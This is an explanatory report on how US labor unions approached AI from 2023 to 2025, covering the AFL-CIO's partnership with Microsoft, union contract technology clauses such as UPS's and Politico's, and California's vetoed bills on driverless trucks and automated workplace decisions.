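# American labor unions' strategies on AI, 2023–2025

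## Why did the AFL-CIO make a deal with Microsoft?

Labor unions in the United States took up artificial intelligence (AI) as a bargaining and political issue in 2023, soon after ChatGPT introduced the technology to the general public. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike that year, partly over AI. Between 2023 and 2025, unions in other industries sought influence through contract clauses on new technology, state bills on driverless vehicles and workplace software, and national policy statements. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, also formed a partnership with Microsoft.

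### Unions and the duty to bargain

The AFL-CIO has 63 member unions, which represent roughly 15 million workers, according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025). The federation lobbies, does research and coordinates campaigns, but it does not negotiate its member unions' contracts and cannot order them to strike or settle. The Teamsters, with 1.3 million members in the US and Canada, left the federation in 2005 after a dispute over how much it should spend on recruiting new members, and they pursue their own AI policy.

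Few American workers belong to unions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers were members in 2025, half the 1983 rate. The rate was 5.9 percent in the private sector and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, which include much computing work.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires private employers to bargain in good faith with their workers' union over wages, hours and working conditions, though neither side has to agree to anything. (State laws govern teachers and most other state and local employees.) An employer must usually bargain before changing how it monitors or disciplines staff. The law is less clear on whether it must bargain over a decision to replace workers with machines. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company need not bargain over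 closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, but must bargain over the effects on its workers, such as severance pay. The Court expressly left automation to be decided in later cases on their particular facts. Employers therefore tend to say that the decision is theirs alone and offer to bargain only over its effects, unless a contract already settles the question. Employers have no duty to bargain where workers have no union, which is the case for more than nine out of ten private-sector jobs.

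### The partnership of December 2023

An agreement with a willing company was one way to get around this weakness. On December 11, 2023, AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler and Microsoft President Brad Smith announced a partnership with three goals, set out in a joint statement (Microsoft, 2023). First, Microsoft would inform labor leaders and workers about AI through sessions with its experts from early 2024, online material, and workshops for particular occupations through 2026. Second, union leaders would share workers' expertise with Microsoft's developers and researchers, mainly at summits. Third, the partners would support public policy on skills, including more registered apprenticeships and more money for career and technical education.

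The statement also contained a neutrality framework. In a neutrality agreement, an employer promises not to campaign against its workers forming a union. Without one, an employer may argue against the union up to an election run by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees private-sector organizing.

Microsoft had been moving toward neutrality on unions for eighteen months before the deal. In June 2022 it published four principles, accepting its employees' legal right to unionize and promising to work with unions on private agreements about how employees would make that choice. It also assured employees that they would "never need to organize to have a dialogue with Microsoft's leaders". Later that month the company signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an AFL-CIO affiliate. Microsoft was then seeking regulators' approval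 to buy the game company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. CWA had raised concerns about the purchase, but Microsoft (2022) reported that the union supported it once they had the agreement.

The CWA agreement was to take effect at Activision Blizzard 60 days after the purchase closed. When employees showed interest in a union, Microsoft would stay neutral. According to NABET-CWA's *CWA and Microsoft Announce Historic Labor Neutrality Agreement*, union organizers would have access to the site, and employees could discuss membership with them and with each other. Each worker would then sign a card or vote confidentially, and a neutral third party would oversee the process instead of the labor board. If the union won, Microsoft would recognize it and contract talks would begin. Any dispute about the agreement that the two sides could not resolve would go to fast-track arbitration. About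 300 workers at ZeniMax, a game company Microsoft already owned, formed a union this way in early 2023.

The AFL-CIO framework opened the same route to the rest of the company, but each group of workers first had to negotiate its own neutrality agreement on similar terms. About 100,000 US workers were eligible, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft Agrees to Remain Neutral in Union Campaigns*. Smith told Reuters that the framework also dealt with employees of Microsoft's suppliers, in a report the Ohio AFL-CIO reposted as *Microsoft, AFL-CIO Reach Deal on AI, Labor Neutrality*.

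The deal gave the AFL-CIO a written commitment from a company it could not compel, in an industry where unions had almost no members, and a chance to comment on software before employers bought it. Microsoft's reasons are less obvious, since its purchase of Activision had closed two months earlier and no longer needed union support. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described the deal as part of a public campaign to set Microsoft apart from its rivals on AI's effect on workers. The contrast with Amazon, which was fighting unions, could also help Microsoft with regulators and politicians friendly to labor. The announcement came weeks after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, and Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor. Smith said the partnership had been in preparation for months and denied that the events at OpenAI had prompted it, though he thought they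 perhaps strengthened the case for one.

The joint statement set no limit on job cuts at Microsoft and no conditions on the products Microsoft sells to other employers, through which most union members would encounter its AI. On job cuts, Smith said at the launch, "I can't sit here and say it will never displace a job". In January 2024 Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership*, an essay by Philip Freeman of the European Trade Union Institute, noted that the partners had not published the terms. The arrangement was not a collective agreement and did not seem to be any other kind of binding contract, so the AFL-CIO would depend on Microsoft's goodwill for the quality of the information it received and any response to its feedback. Freeman also doubted whether OpenAI, whose models drew most of the public attention, would take part.

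### What followed

The best publicly documented of the promised exchanges is a two-day AI Labor Summit in 2024, which ended at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. GeekWire reported that leaders of unions for teachers, nurses, electricians, public employees, communications workers and entertainment professionals attended. The meeting was closed to the press. Asked how union feedback would change products, Smith gave the early example of work with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) on automating basic tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint slides. That is convenient for teachers, but it does not address the worry Shuler raised at the same event, that hospitals would use AI to give each nurse more patients.

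By April 2026, more than 1,500 instructors at union training centers had taken part in AI literacy programs, according to Microsoft's *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026). These programs came out of a separate collaboration with North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, and the figure measures only attendance. The article restates the aims of the 2023 partnership but doesn't report how many sessions it held, which products changed or which laws the partners helped to pass. The AFL-CIO issued its October 2025 principles on AI under its own name. Neither the partners nor any outsider appears to have published an evaluation of the partnership, so its first and third goals remain largely announcements.

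Neutrality has a much better record. More than 3,500 workers in Microsoft's Xbox division have joined CWA unions since 2022, according to CWA's *Union Video Game Workers Fight for Rights Amidst Xbox Layoffs*. It is unclear how much of this growth came from the AFL-CIO deal. The Activision Blizzard agreement predated the deal, while the extension of neutrality to all eligible ZeniMax workers came in 2024 and fits the framework's model of separate agreements. These union members all work in games, and when GeekWire covered the 2024 summit, unions had still made no headway among Microsoft's own US engineers and office staff, who made up much of the 100,000.

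The agreements were also temporary. The one covering Activision Blizzard expired in October 2025, and workers hurried to vote before it did. Aftermath's *Battle.net Workers Unionize As Microsoft Neutrality Agreement Expires* reported that nearly 400 people who run Blizzard's online platform had formed two unions before the deadline. About 100 developers of the card game *Hearthstone* organized the same week, and one of them told Aftermath that learning of the deadline had been "a wake up call". People who had worked under the agreement evidently thought organizing would be harder without it, which is better evidence of its value than either signatory's statements. Protection for suppliers' employees looks weaker. 404 Media's *Microsoft QA Contractors Say They Were Laid Off for Attempting to Unionize* reported that CWA had filed a charge alleging that a testing company under contract to Activision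 laid off a whole team for organizing.

By October 2025, only two of the recognized groups, both made up of game testers, had finished negotiating contracts, and each had taken years. A ZeniMax developer complained in June 2026 that Microsoft had cut bargaining from about twelve hours a month to four. In GamesBeat's *CWA-represented workers at Xbox criticize Microsoft management and pending layoffs*, the company replied that it was negotiating in good faith and had already reached several agreements.

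Meanwhile, Microsoft announced about 9,000 layoffs on July 2, 2025, just under 4 percent of its workforce, bringing the year's total to 15,000 (Edwards, 2025, *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive*). CWA members were among those affected, whereas the union had counted none among the 650 people laid off from the gaming division in 2024. A year later Microsoft announced 3,200 planned cuts at Xbox, and hundreds of union members lost their jobs in the first wave. It is unclear how far AI caused any of these cuts. CWA officials called it a looming threat, while the head of Xbox pointed to falling revenue and thin margins.

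Neutrality could not have prevented the layoffs, because it covers only how workers form a union. A union can, however, bargain over the consequences of layoffs. According to CWA, nearly 1,900 Blizzard workers ratified contracts in September 2026 that give laid-off members four extra weeks of severance and a claim on open positions for 14 months. The contracts also require Blizzard to bargain over its use of AI. CWA won these terms through two years of negotiation with the company, and the 2023 partnership had promised none of them.

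### The teachers' academy and the charge of lending credibility

Six days after the July 2025 layoffs, the AFT, an AFL-CIO affiliate with about 1.8 million members, entered a closer arrangement with the industry. Klein (2025) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged $23 million over five years for free AI training for teachers and for a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, Anthropic $500,000, and OpenAI $10 million, including $2 million in engineering help, computing access and other resources. The goal is to train 400,000 educators, about one in ten US teachers.

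The AFL-CIO partnership had no published budget or numerical goal. The academy has both, so outsiders will be able to judge whether it meets its target. But the academy leaves a union dependent on AI companies for the money to teach its members about those companies' products.

Critics think the deal's real purpose is to win Microsoft the endorsement of unions. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) argues that the AFT is endorsing a program meant to tie a generation of teachers and students to Microsoft software. The site is a Trotskyist publication hostile to union leaderships in general, but its point about endorsement does not depend on its politics. Construction union leaders came close to making the same point when they told Axios, in *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026),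 that their involvement could ease public skepticism about AI projects, including concern over electricity and water use. Unlike teachers, construction union members build data centers, so their unions have their own reasons to want the projects approved.

AFT President Randi Weingarten replies that the union approached the companies: "We went to them, they didn't come to us". The argument is that AI is entering classrooms anyway, and that teachers who understand it and have a union negotiating for them can set limits that Congress has not. This argument gained some support in September 2026, when Microsoft signed a 30-page agreement with the academy on AI in schools. The agreement bars the company from using student or teacher data to train AI models, apart from specific safety-related data, and bans chatbots that simulate personal relationships with students, according to *Microsoft Agrees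 to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). It also provides for audits and legal enforcement. Weingarten said that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list", a standard that the AI commitments in the AFL-CIO's 2023 partnership do not appear to meet.

The new agreement also has gaps. Microsoft may still use data stripped of identifying details to improve products, and researchers have shown that AI can often re-identify people from such data. The World Socialist Web Site adds that the definitions exclude general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams, that school districts must request the protections, and that the agreement lapses after two years. If this reading of the definitions is right, the exclusion is serious because schools use these products every day. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026)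 reported that the children's advocacy group Fairplay praised the unions but questioned whether AI products belong in schools at all.

The union has accepted the companies' money, but it does not reliably promote their products. Michael Mulgrew leads the United Federation of Teachers, the AFT's New York City affiliate and a partner in the academy. He welcomed the Microsoft agreement as a start on student privacy, but he still supports the city's decision to bar students from using AI tools for a year, except in some high schools. He wants teachers with AI training to examine the materials before anyone considers lifting the restriction.

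## What did union contracts say about automation and AI, and could they be enforced?

A union contract binds an employer in a way that the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft did not. Many contracts contain a technology clause, which governs how the employer may introduce automation or AI. Unions were negotiating these clauses long before ChatGPT. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020), written for the UC Berkeley Labor Center, describes their approaches.

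The mildest clauses require advance notice, which gives a union time to prepare but no power over the outcome. Others require the employer to bargain, sometimes over the decision to adopt a technology but more often only over its effects on workers. A few ban a specific technology. Job guarantees protect employment, for instance by giving union members any new tasks that a machine creates. Retraining and severance terms help workers whose jobs are eliminated. Surveillance clauses limit what an employer may record or how it may use the data to discipline workers, and human-review clauses require a person to check the software's output.

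In December 2023, CWA published principles for bargaining over AI. CWA reported that a committee of members from call centers, telecommunications, journalism and tech drafted them, including people who work on AI systems at Google's parent company. Bloomberg Law's *Communications Union Sets AI Plan as Tech Organizing Ramps Up* (2023) reported that the union wanted contracts to guard against "invasive" surveillance, automated decisions on hiring, firing and discipline, and the use of AI to raise quotas. The contracts that unions signed in these years relied more on notice and bargaining.

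### How a union enforces a clause

A worker or union that believes the employer has broken the contract files a grievance, a formal complaint that moves up through management. If management rejects it, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides choose and pay. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's ruling.

The contract for game testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax has a typical grievance procedure, set out in CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025). A tester or the union has 30 days to complain in writing. The complaint goes to the supervisor, then the department head, then the company's labor relations office, and each has 15 business days to hold a meeting and another 15 to answer. If the union is still dissatisfied, it can try mediation or go to arbitration. To choose an arbitrator, the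 two sides take turns striking names from an agreed list until one remains. That arbitrator should offer a hearing date within six months. The ruling is final, but the arbitrator may not add to the contract or change its terms, and so cannot make a vague clause more specific.

If both sides use all the time allowed, the hearing comes more than a year after the complaint. The procedure does not require the company to switch off disputed software in the meantime. The union cannot strike over it either, because it agreed not to strike until the contract expires in April 2028. Most American unions also agree not to strike during a contract, so the wording of a clause matters a great deal.

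### UPS: drones and driverless vehicles

The Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS covers about 340,000 workers and runs until July 2028. In a summary for members, the Teamsters (2023) described new language that "prevents the introduction of drones, driverless vehicles, platooning, or shifting" unless UPS bargains over the technology first. (In platooning, trucks follow one another closely under electronic control.)

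Under the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), UPS may introduce drones and the other technologies the contract covers without the union's consent, but it must give the union six months' notice and bargain over "the effects" on its drivers. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to a national committee with equal numbers from each side, and a deadlock there can go to binding arbitration.

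A broader rule applies to other equipment changes that alter jobs or reduce the number of workers. UPS must give the union the details and then meet to discuss the effects. Except in emergencies, it cannot make the change until it has given 45 days' notice and held the meeting. Solomon, in *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies*, reports that Teamsters President Sean O'Brien told members "the company could just implement" under the previous contract. This was an exaggeration, because when the union negotiated that contract in 2018, Supply Chain Dive reported that the union would get notice of new technology and meet UPS at least three times a year to review planned changes. The 2023 contract strengthened these terms by requiring UPS to wait before making changes.

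The contract also guarantees that if new technology creates work that replaces or modifies what union members do, union members will do the new work, with training if they need it. This would protect a driver whose job became supervising a machine from inside the van, but it would do much less for a driver whose van could run without a person.

The surveillance terms are more specific. UPS may not discipline an employee based solely on GPS or similar tracking data; it needs a manager's direct observation or other evidence. It must disable the recording functions of any driver-facing camera and prove this to the union on request. O'Brien said that UPS could not use data from any technology to discipline drivers, but the contract makes an exception for dishonesty, defined as intent to defraud the company, and tracking data can still support a case that rests on other evidence. Even so, a driver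 can tell whether UPS has broken these rules, and an arbitrator can rule on them without predicting how driverless vans will develop.

### Las Vegas hotels: notice and severance

The Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas, reached agreements with the big casino companies in November 2023, days before a strike deadline. About 25,000 of the workers were at MGM Resorts, where 99 percent of votes were for the contract (Ross, 2023, *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*). The union's secretary-treasurer, Ted Pappageorge, said companies must give six months' notice of new technology, involve the union in choosing prototypes and vendors, and offer training to affected workers. They must also bargain over any technology that tracks workers' movements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wynn Staff Seals Union Pact, Strengthening Hold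 on Vegas Casinos*.

Workers displaced by technology receive $2,000 for each year of service, plus six months of health and pension benefits. A check-in clerk with ten years at the hotel would therefore get $20,000 plus the benefits. At the time, the average worker earned about $26 an hour including benefits, so $20,000 equaled roughly 19 weeks of full-time pay and benefits. The union expected that average to reach $35 by the end of the five-year contract, when $20,000 would equal only about 14 weeks.

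This is a modest cost for the hotel. Leaving aside the continued benefits and the price of the machine, the hotel would recover the severance in less than five months by not employing the clerk. The payment helps the person who leaves, but it probably won't stop a company from installing a check-in kiosk that works.

A union can easily enforce a fixed severance payment once it has shown that the payment is due, but it is harder to establish why someone lost a job. A hotel might install kiosks, wait for clerks to quit and not replace them, in which case nobody qualifies for severance. It might also lay off clerks during a slow season and blame weak demand.

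### The ports: a strike over automation

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), an AFL-CIO affiliate, represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. Its previous contract ruled out fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human involvement. In June 2024, while that contract was still in force, the union broke off talks on a new one because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without ILA labor. The ILA considered this a breach.

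About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on October 1, 2024, the union's first coast-wide strike since 1977. It lasted three days. The employers, represented by the United States Maritime Alliance, offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and the two sides postponed the question of automation until January. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly took the union's side.

The ILA had also wanted to keep out more semi-automated cranes, which stack containers largely by themselves while a worker guides part of the move remotely. The six-year contract that members ratified in February 2025 keeps the ban on full automation but lets employers introduce semi-automated equipment if they also protect and add union jobs. Employers that introduce this equipment must settle staffing with the union.

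The contract has its own dispute procedure, but the Mobile case suggests that the ILA's main sanction is the threat of a strike when a contract expires. Dockworkers can then stop much of the country's trade within hours, and employers know it. Few unions have comparable power, so the ILA's terms are a poor guide to what other unions can expect.

### ZeniMax: principles and effects

CWA and ZeniMax agreed on AI terms in December 2023, while still negotiating their first contract. The company would notify the union when AI might affect the work of its 376 members there and bargain over the impact if the union asked. It also accepted six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. CWA called the agreement the first of its kind in the video game industry. The agreement was tentative, and members did not ratify the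 full contract until June 2025, after more than two years of bargaining.

The contract states that the employer "must strive to create systems that people trust" and that trustworthy AI "augments human ingenuity". This is softer than the description in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), which said the contract required AI to support workers, not replace them. CWA's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2025) says the six principles are Microsoft's own AI policy and that members can bargain over "the effects" of AI. Under a separate article of the contract, management controls the "methods, processes, and means of performing the work" and has no duty to bargain over those decisions unless another article provides for it.

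If ZeniMax decided to have AI test its games, the union could negotiate over severance, transfers and training, but it would struggle to persuade an arbitrator that the company had failed to "strive". If ZeniMax gave no notice, the union would have a much better case.

Bargaining over the effects of a company's decision is still useful to workers. Windows Central reported that after Microsoft canceled a game at ZeniMax Online Studios in 2025, unionized employees there who had no contract yet kept their jobs while CWA and the company negotiated severance. Many could still lose their jobs, but they had more time and a union to negotiate for them.

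### Politico: a clause before an arbitrator

The PEN Guild, a NewsGuild unit of about 270 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet the publication's ethical standards and have human oversight.

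Politico then introduced two AI products without giving notice. Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words that cited Politico journalists' work. No editor checked either product's output before readers saw it.

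The union filed grievances in August 2024, and the hearing took place on July 11, 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). On November 26, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight. The summaries contained factual errors that Politico had not corrected, and the reports contained "glaring errors" and misreadings of their sources. The arbitrator wrote that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

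The ruling left open what Politico had to do next. The two sides negotiated for months, and in 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The Politico ruling is good evidence that a technology clause can stop a product, though not quickly. It came fifteen months after the grievances, long after the convention and the debate. The case was also fairly easy, since Politico had given no notice of either tool. A more careful employer could give 60 days' notice, bargain in good faith and perhaps go ahead without an agreement. That employer would still have to meet the human-oversight requirement, which an arbitrator can test by checking whether an editor read the text before publication.

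NewsGuild called the ruling an important precedent for the news industry. Other unions can cite it, but arbitrators interpret one contract at a time and do not have to follow each other's decisions. The ruling would be of little use to tech workers at The New York Times, for example, because their employer can comply with their clause on generative AI without changing anything. They struck for eight days and won a committee that meets twice a year, if the union asks, "to discuss the potential impact" of the technology, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*.

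### How many workers have such clauses?

Nobody has a full count of the union contracts that address automation or AI. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's inventory of technology clauses is a collection of examples, so it cannot show how common such clauses are. NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios that between 85 and 90 of its contracts had explicit AI terms.

Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) provides the best estimate across industries, based on a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. The survey covered electronic monitoring and automated management, but not clauses on robots or AI-written text. Thirty-eight percent of members said their contract had at least one term on monitoring or automated management. The most common was notice of new monitoring tools, at 23 percent, and only 12 percent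 reported a right to correct the data.

Another 42 percent did not know whether their contract had any of these terms, so the true figure could be much higher. The survey did not check the contracts, so some who said yes may also be mistaken. Workers who have never heard of a clause are unlikely to file a grievance under it.

Union members with the oldest contracts were the most likely to report clauses on monitoring. The share was 51 percent for contracts negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 23 percent for 2022, 31 percent for 2023, and 36 percent for 2024 or 2025. If members' answers are roughly right, these clauses became more common in new contracts after 2022, as attention to AI grew, but remained less common than in the oldest ones. Coverage also doesn't match need very closely. Workers in retail and manufacturing report above-average monitoring, but union members in those industries are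 among the least likely to report a clause about it.

These figures describe union members, and unions acknowledge that their contracts do little for anyone else. "Without a contract and without a union, you have no say," Schleuss said. In 2025 unions represented only 4.4 percent of workers in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. People in both fields already do much of their work on a screen, and AI could spread quickly there.

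### The employers' case and labor's proposed remedy

Employers object that technology clauses delay changes that would raise productivity. A six-month notice period is long for AI software, which the supplier may have replaced with a new version before the period ends. Unionized companies also compete with non-union ones. If UPS cannot match Amazon's delivery costs, it will lose packages to Amazon, and Teamsters will lose jobs. The port employers argued that terminals with no room to expand could handle more cargo only by stacking containers more densely, which semi-automated cranes make possible.

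Some employers refuse any limit on their use of AI. In its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), Harvard University rejected a union's proposal for an AI article in its contract. The university insisted that it could use AI "in its sole discretion" and offered only a forum for discussion.

The argument about competition is hard to dismiss because a clause binds one company but not its non-union rivals. How much the clauses reduce productivity is less certain. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in 2018 that automated ports had lower operating costs than conventional ones but were less productive. Politico's tools were fast, but the company sells reliable information, and the tools' errors appeared under its name. Most of the clauses described here also delay a technology or attach conditions to it, but let the employer adopt it eventually.

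Unions respond to non-union rivals by trying to bring more workplaces under contract. The Economic Policy Institute, a union-friendly think tank, published the brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* in November 2026 with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and two other groups. The brief argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and need unions to win protections. It calls on policymakers to strengthen bargaining through bills like the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act.

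The PRO Act would fine employers that illegally obstruct organizing. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract, even with a mediator, arbitrators would set its terms. Arbitration could have spared the ZeniMax testers much of their two-year wait for enforceable AI terms. The House passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. The bill would not require employers to bargain over the decision to automate, so unions would still have to win that right one contract at a time.

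## What happened to the state bills on driverless vehicles and workplace AI?

Unlike a union contract, a state law also covers non-union employers. Unions therefore asked state legislatures to require a person on board every heavy driverless vehicle, and human review when software recommends disciplining or firing someone. The main contest was in California, where the Democratic legislature passed bills of both kinds. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed three of them between 2023 and 2025, then signed a narrower workplace bill in 2026.

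### What the truck bills required

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates self-driving vehicles under a 2012 law. Its rules let companies run driverless cars but excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which can do much more damage in a collision. After years of being lobbied, the DMV held a workshop in January 2023 on whether to allow these heavier vehicles. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had introduced Assembly Bill (AB) 316 the day before.

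The bill would have required heavy autonomous vehicles on public roads to carry a human safety operator, a trained person who could take over or shut the vehicle off. The operator would have needed the same qualifications as an ordinary driver of that vehicle. The requirement would have covered test runs as well as commercial trips, and vehicles ranging from UPS delivery vans to the biggest trucks, according to the Associated Press' *Bill requiring human drivers for self-driving trucks vetoed* (2023). The Teamsters' contract with UPS, by contrast, lets the company introduce driverless vans after notice and bargaining.

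The bill would have required manufacturers to report to the DMV, within 10 days, any collision that caused death, injury or property damage, and to file an annual report, according to La (2023), writing for the news site CalMatters. The DMV would have reported to the legislature on safety and jobs by January 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later. Smart Cities Dive reported that the DMV would also have recommended whether to keep the operator, and that lawmakers and the governor would have had to approve any change. The 2024 bill, AB 2286, moved the 2029 date to 2030, according to CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). Newsom called the two bills "nearly identical".

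### The evidence on safety

Labor's safety argument drew on the record of driverless cars in San Francisco. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023), an analysis for lawmakers, described cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours, and drove through emergency scenes. The California Labor Federation, the AFL-CIO's state body, argued that an 80,000-pound driverless truck would cause far more harm if it malfunctioned or braked suddenly on a freeway, and that hackers could turn one into a weapon.

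Unions also had reason to doubt the regulator. By March 2023 the DMV had never suspended or revoked a permit because of how a vehicle drove, even after a crash led the robotaxi company Cruise to recall 80 cars. It had often relaxed a company's limits within weeks of an incident. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce replied that safety experts at the DMV and the highway patrol, not legislators, should set the standards. In October 2023, a month after the first veto, the DMV did suspend Cruise's driverless permits, but only after one of the company's cars had dragged and badly hurt a pedestrian.

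Neither side had crash data for driverless heavy trucks in California, because the state did not allow them. The committee cited RAND, a research organization, which had reported that it could take decades to learn whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, and autonomous vehicles had driven far too few miles for a comparison. Companies often pointed out that human error causes 94 percent of collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that self-driving technology would prevent only about a third of those unless companies programmed vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

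For 63 percent of large trucks in fatal crashes, the critical event was another vehicle, a person or an object in or entering the truck's lane. A computer that brakes faster than a human driver might prevent some of these deaths, but so might automatic emergency braking with a driver still at the wheel. The crash data support cautious testing, which AB 316 would have allowed with an operator on board, but they cannot show when a truck would be safe without one.

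### Three numbers for the jobs at risk

Unions and reporters have put the number of threatened jobs at 200,000, 250,000 and 400,000. In 2023, Teamsters officials told the Associated Press that California had about 200,000 commercial truck drivers. Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) used the same number for jobs under threat. If that number is the count of drivers, it is accurate only if automation could replace every driver in the state.

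Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that California would lose 250,000 jobs if trucks ran without drivers. Her estimate exceeds the Teamsters' count of drivers, so it must include other workers or start from a different count. The Associated Press did not report a method for it.

The largest figure comes from the California Teamsters, who estimated that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of new state rules (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). That is twice the union's own 2023 count of drivers, and its basis is unclear. It may come from a national estimate. In 2022, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed AB 316, published a study that put 461,481 long-distance drivers at risk if the industry fully adopted autonomous trucks. A number that large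 almost certainly covers the whole country.

The same study predicted that layoffs would come slowly and that displaced drivers would find work on shorter routes, which it assumed humans would keep driving. The committee was skeptical, noting that 40 percent of the long-haul workers interviewed for other research lived in rural areas, where short-haul jobs may be scarce. Annual turnover in long-haul trucking is close to 100 percent, so companies could eliminate jobs with fewer layoffs, largely by not replacing people who leave.

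### Why Newsom vetoed the truck bills

AB 316 passed the Senate 36–2 and the Assembly 69–4, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but lawmakers did not override Newsom's. In the Office of the Governor's *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), Newsom called the bill "unnecessary" because the DMV already had the power to regulate heavy vehicles. Truckers News' *CA governor vetos bill requiring drivers in autonomous trucks* reported that he also directed the state's labor agency to develop recommendations on the effect on jobs. His business development office had warned that the bill would push self-driving companies out of the state.

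The second veto message, from the Office of the Governor (2024), put more weight on competition. Thirty-five jurisdictions, including Texas and Arizona, had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles, and California was the only state that actively prohibited them. By then the DMV had drafted rules that would limit these vehicles to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour, bar them from carrying passengers or hazardous materials, and move companies toward driverless operation in phases. Newsom wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, without success.

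The industry association said AB 316 would have imposed a "permanent ban" on autonomous trucks. The state Chamber objected to an "arbitrary date" for keeping the operator (CalChamber 2023). Both descriptions are misleading, because autonomous trucks could have operated with a person inside and the 2029 date was a deadline for a report. But the industry had a real grievance. Even if the trucks proved safe, the requirement for a human operator would have continued until lawmakers and a governor agreed to end it. Labor makes up roughly 40 percent of the cost of trucking, and companies that still had to pay a driver would have had little reason to buy the technology.

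Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, another Democrat, vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

### The 2026 rules and the Teamsters' lawsuit

On April 28, 2026, California lifted its ban on testing autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The first permits went to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI in August, and Kodiak soon had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly near its office in Mountain View. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the permits still require a safety driver behind the wheel and bar the trucks from most streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. For now, every heavy autonomous truck tested in California carries a safety driver, as AB 316 would have required, but without that bill the DMV can decide when the driver is no longer necessary.

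Teamsters California sued on August 5, days before the DMV issued the permits. The union argues that the DMV avoided its legal duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the union calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs and asks the court to stop the DMV from enforcing them. That number of union jobs is doubtful for California alone, since the Teamsters' count of 200,000 drivers included nonunion drivers.

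The suit was still pending in late August 2026. Because the complaint is mainly about procedure, a victory might only delay driverless trucks while the DMV completed the missing analysis and readopted the rules. A delay would still give the Teamsters time to press their case with a new governor, since Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the union of obstruction in its commentary *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026).

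### The "No Robo Bosses Act"

Unions' other main target in California was the use of automated decision systems to make or recommend decisions about workers. State Senator Jerry McNerney's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", defined these systems as software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment. It would have required employers to tell workers about such software before using it on them, and to keep a list of every system in use. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone, and from using it to punish workers for exercising their legal rights. A violation would have carried a $500 civil penalty.

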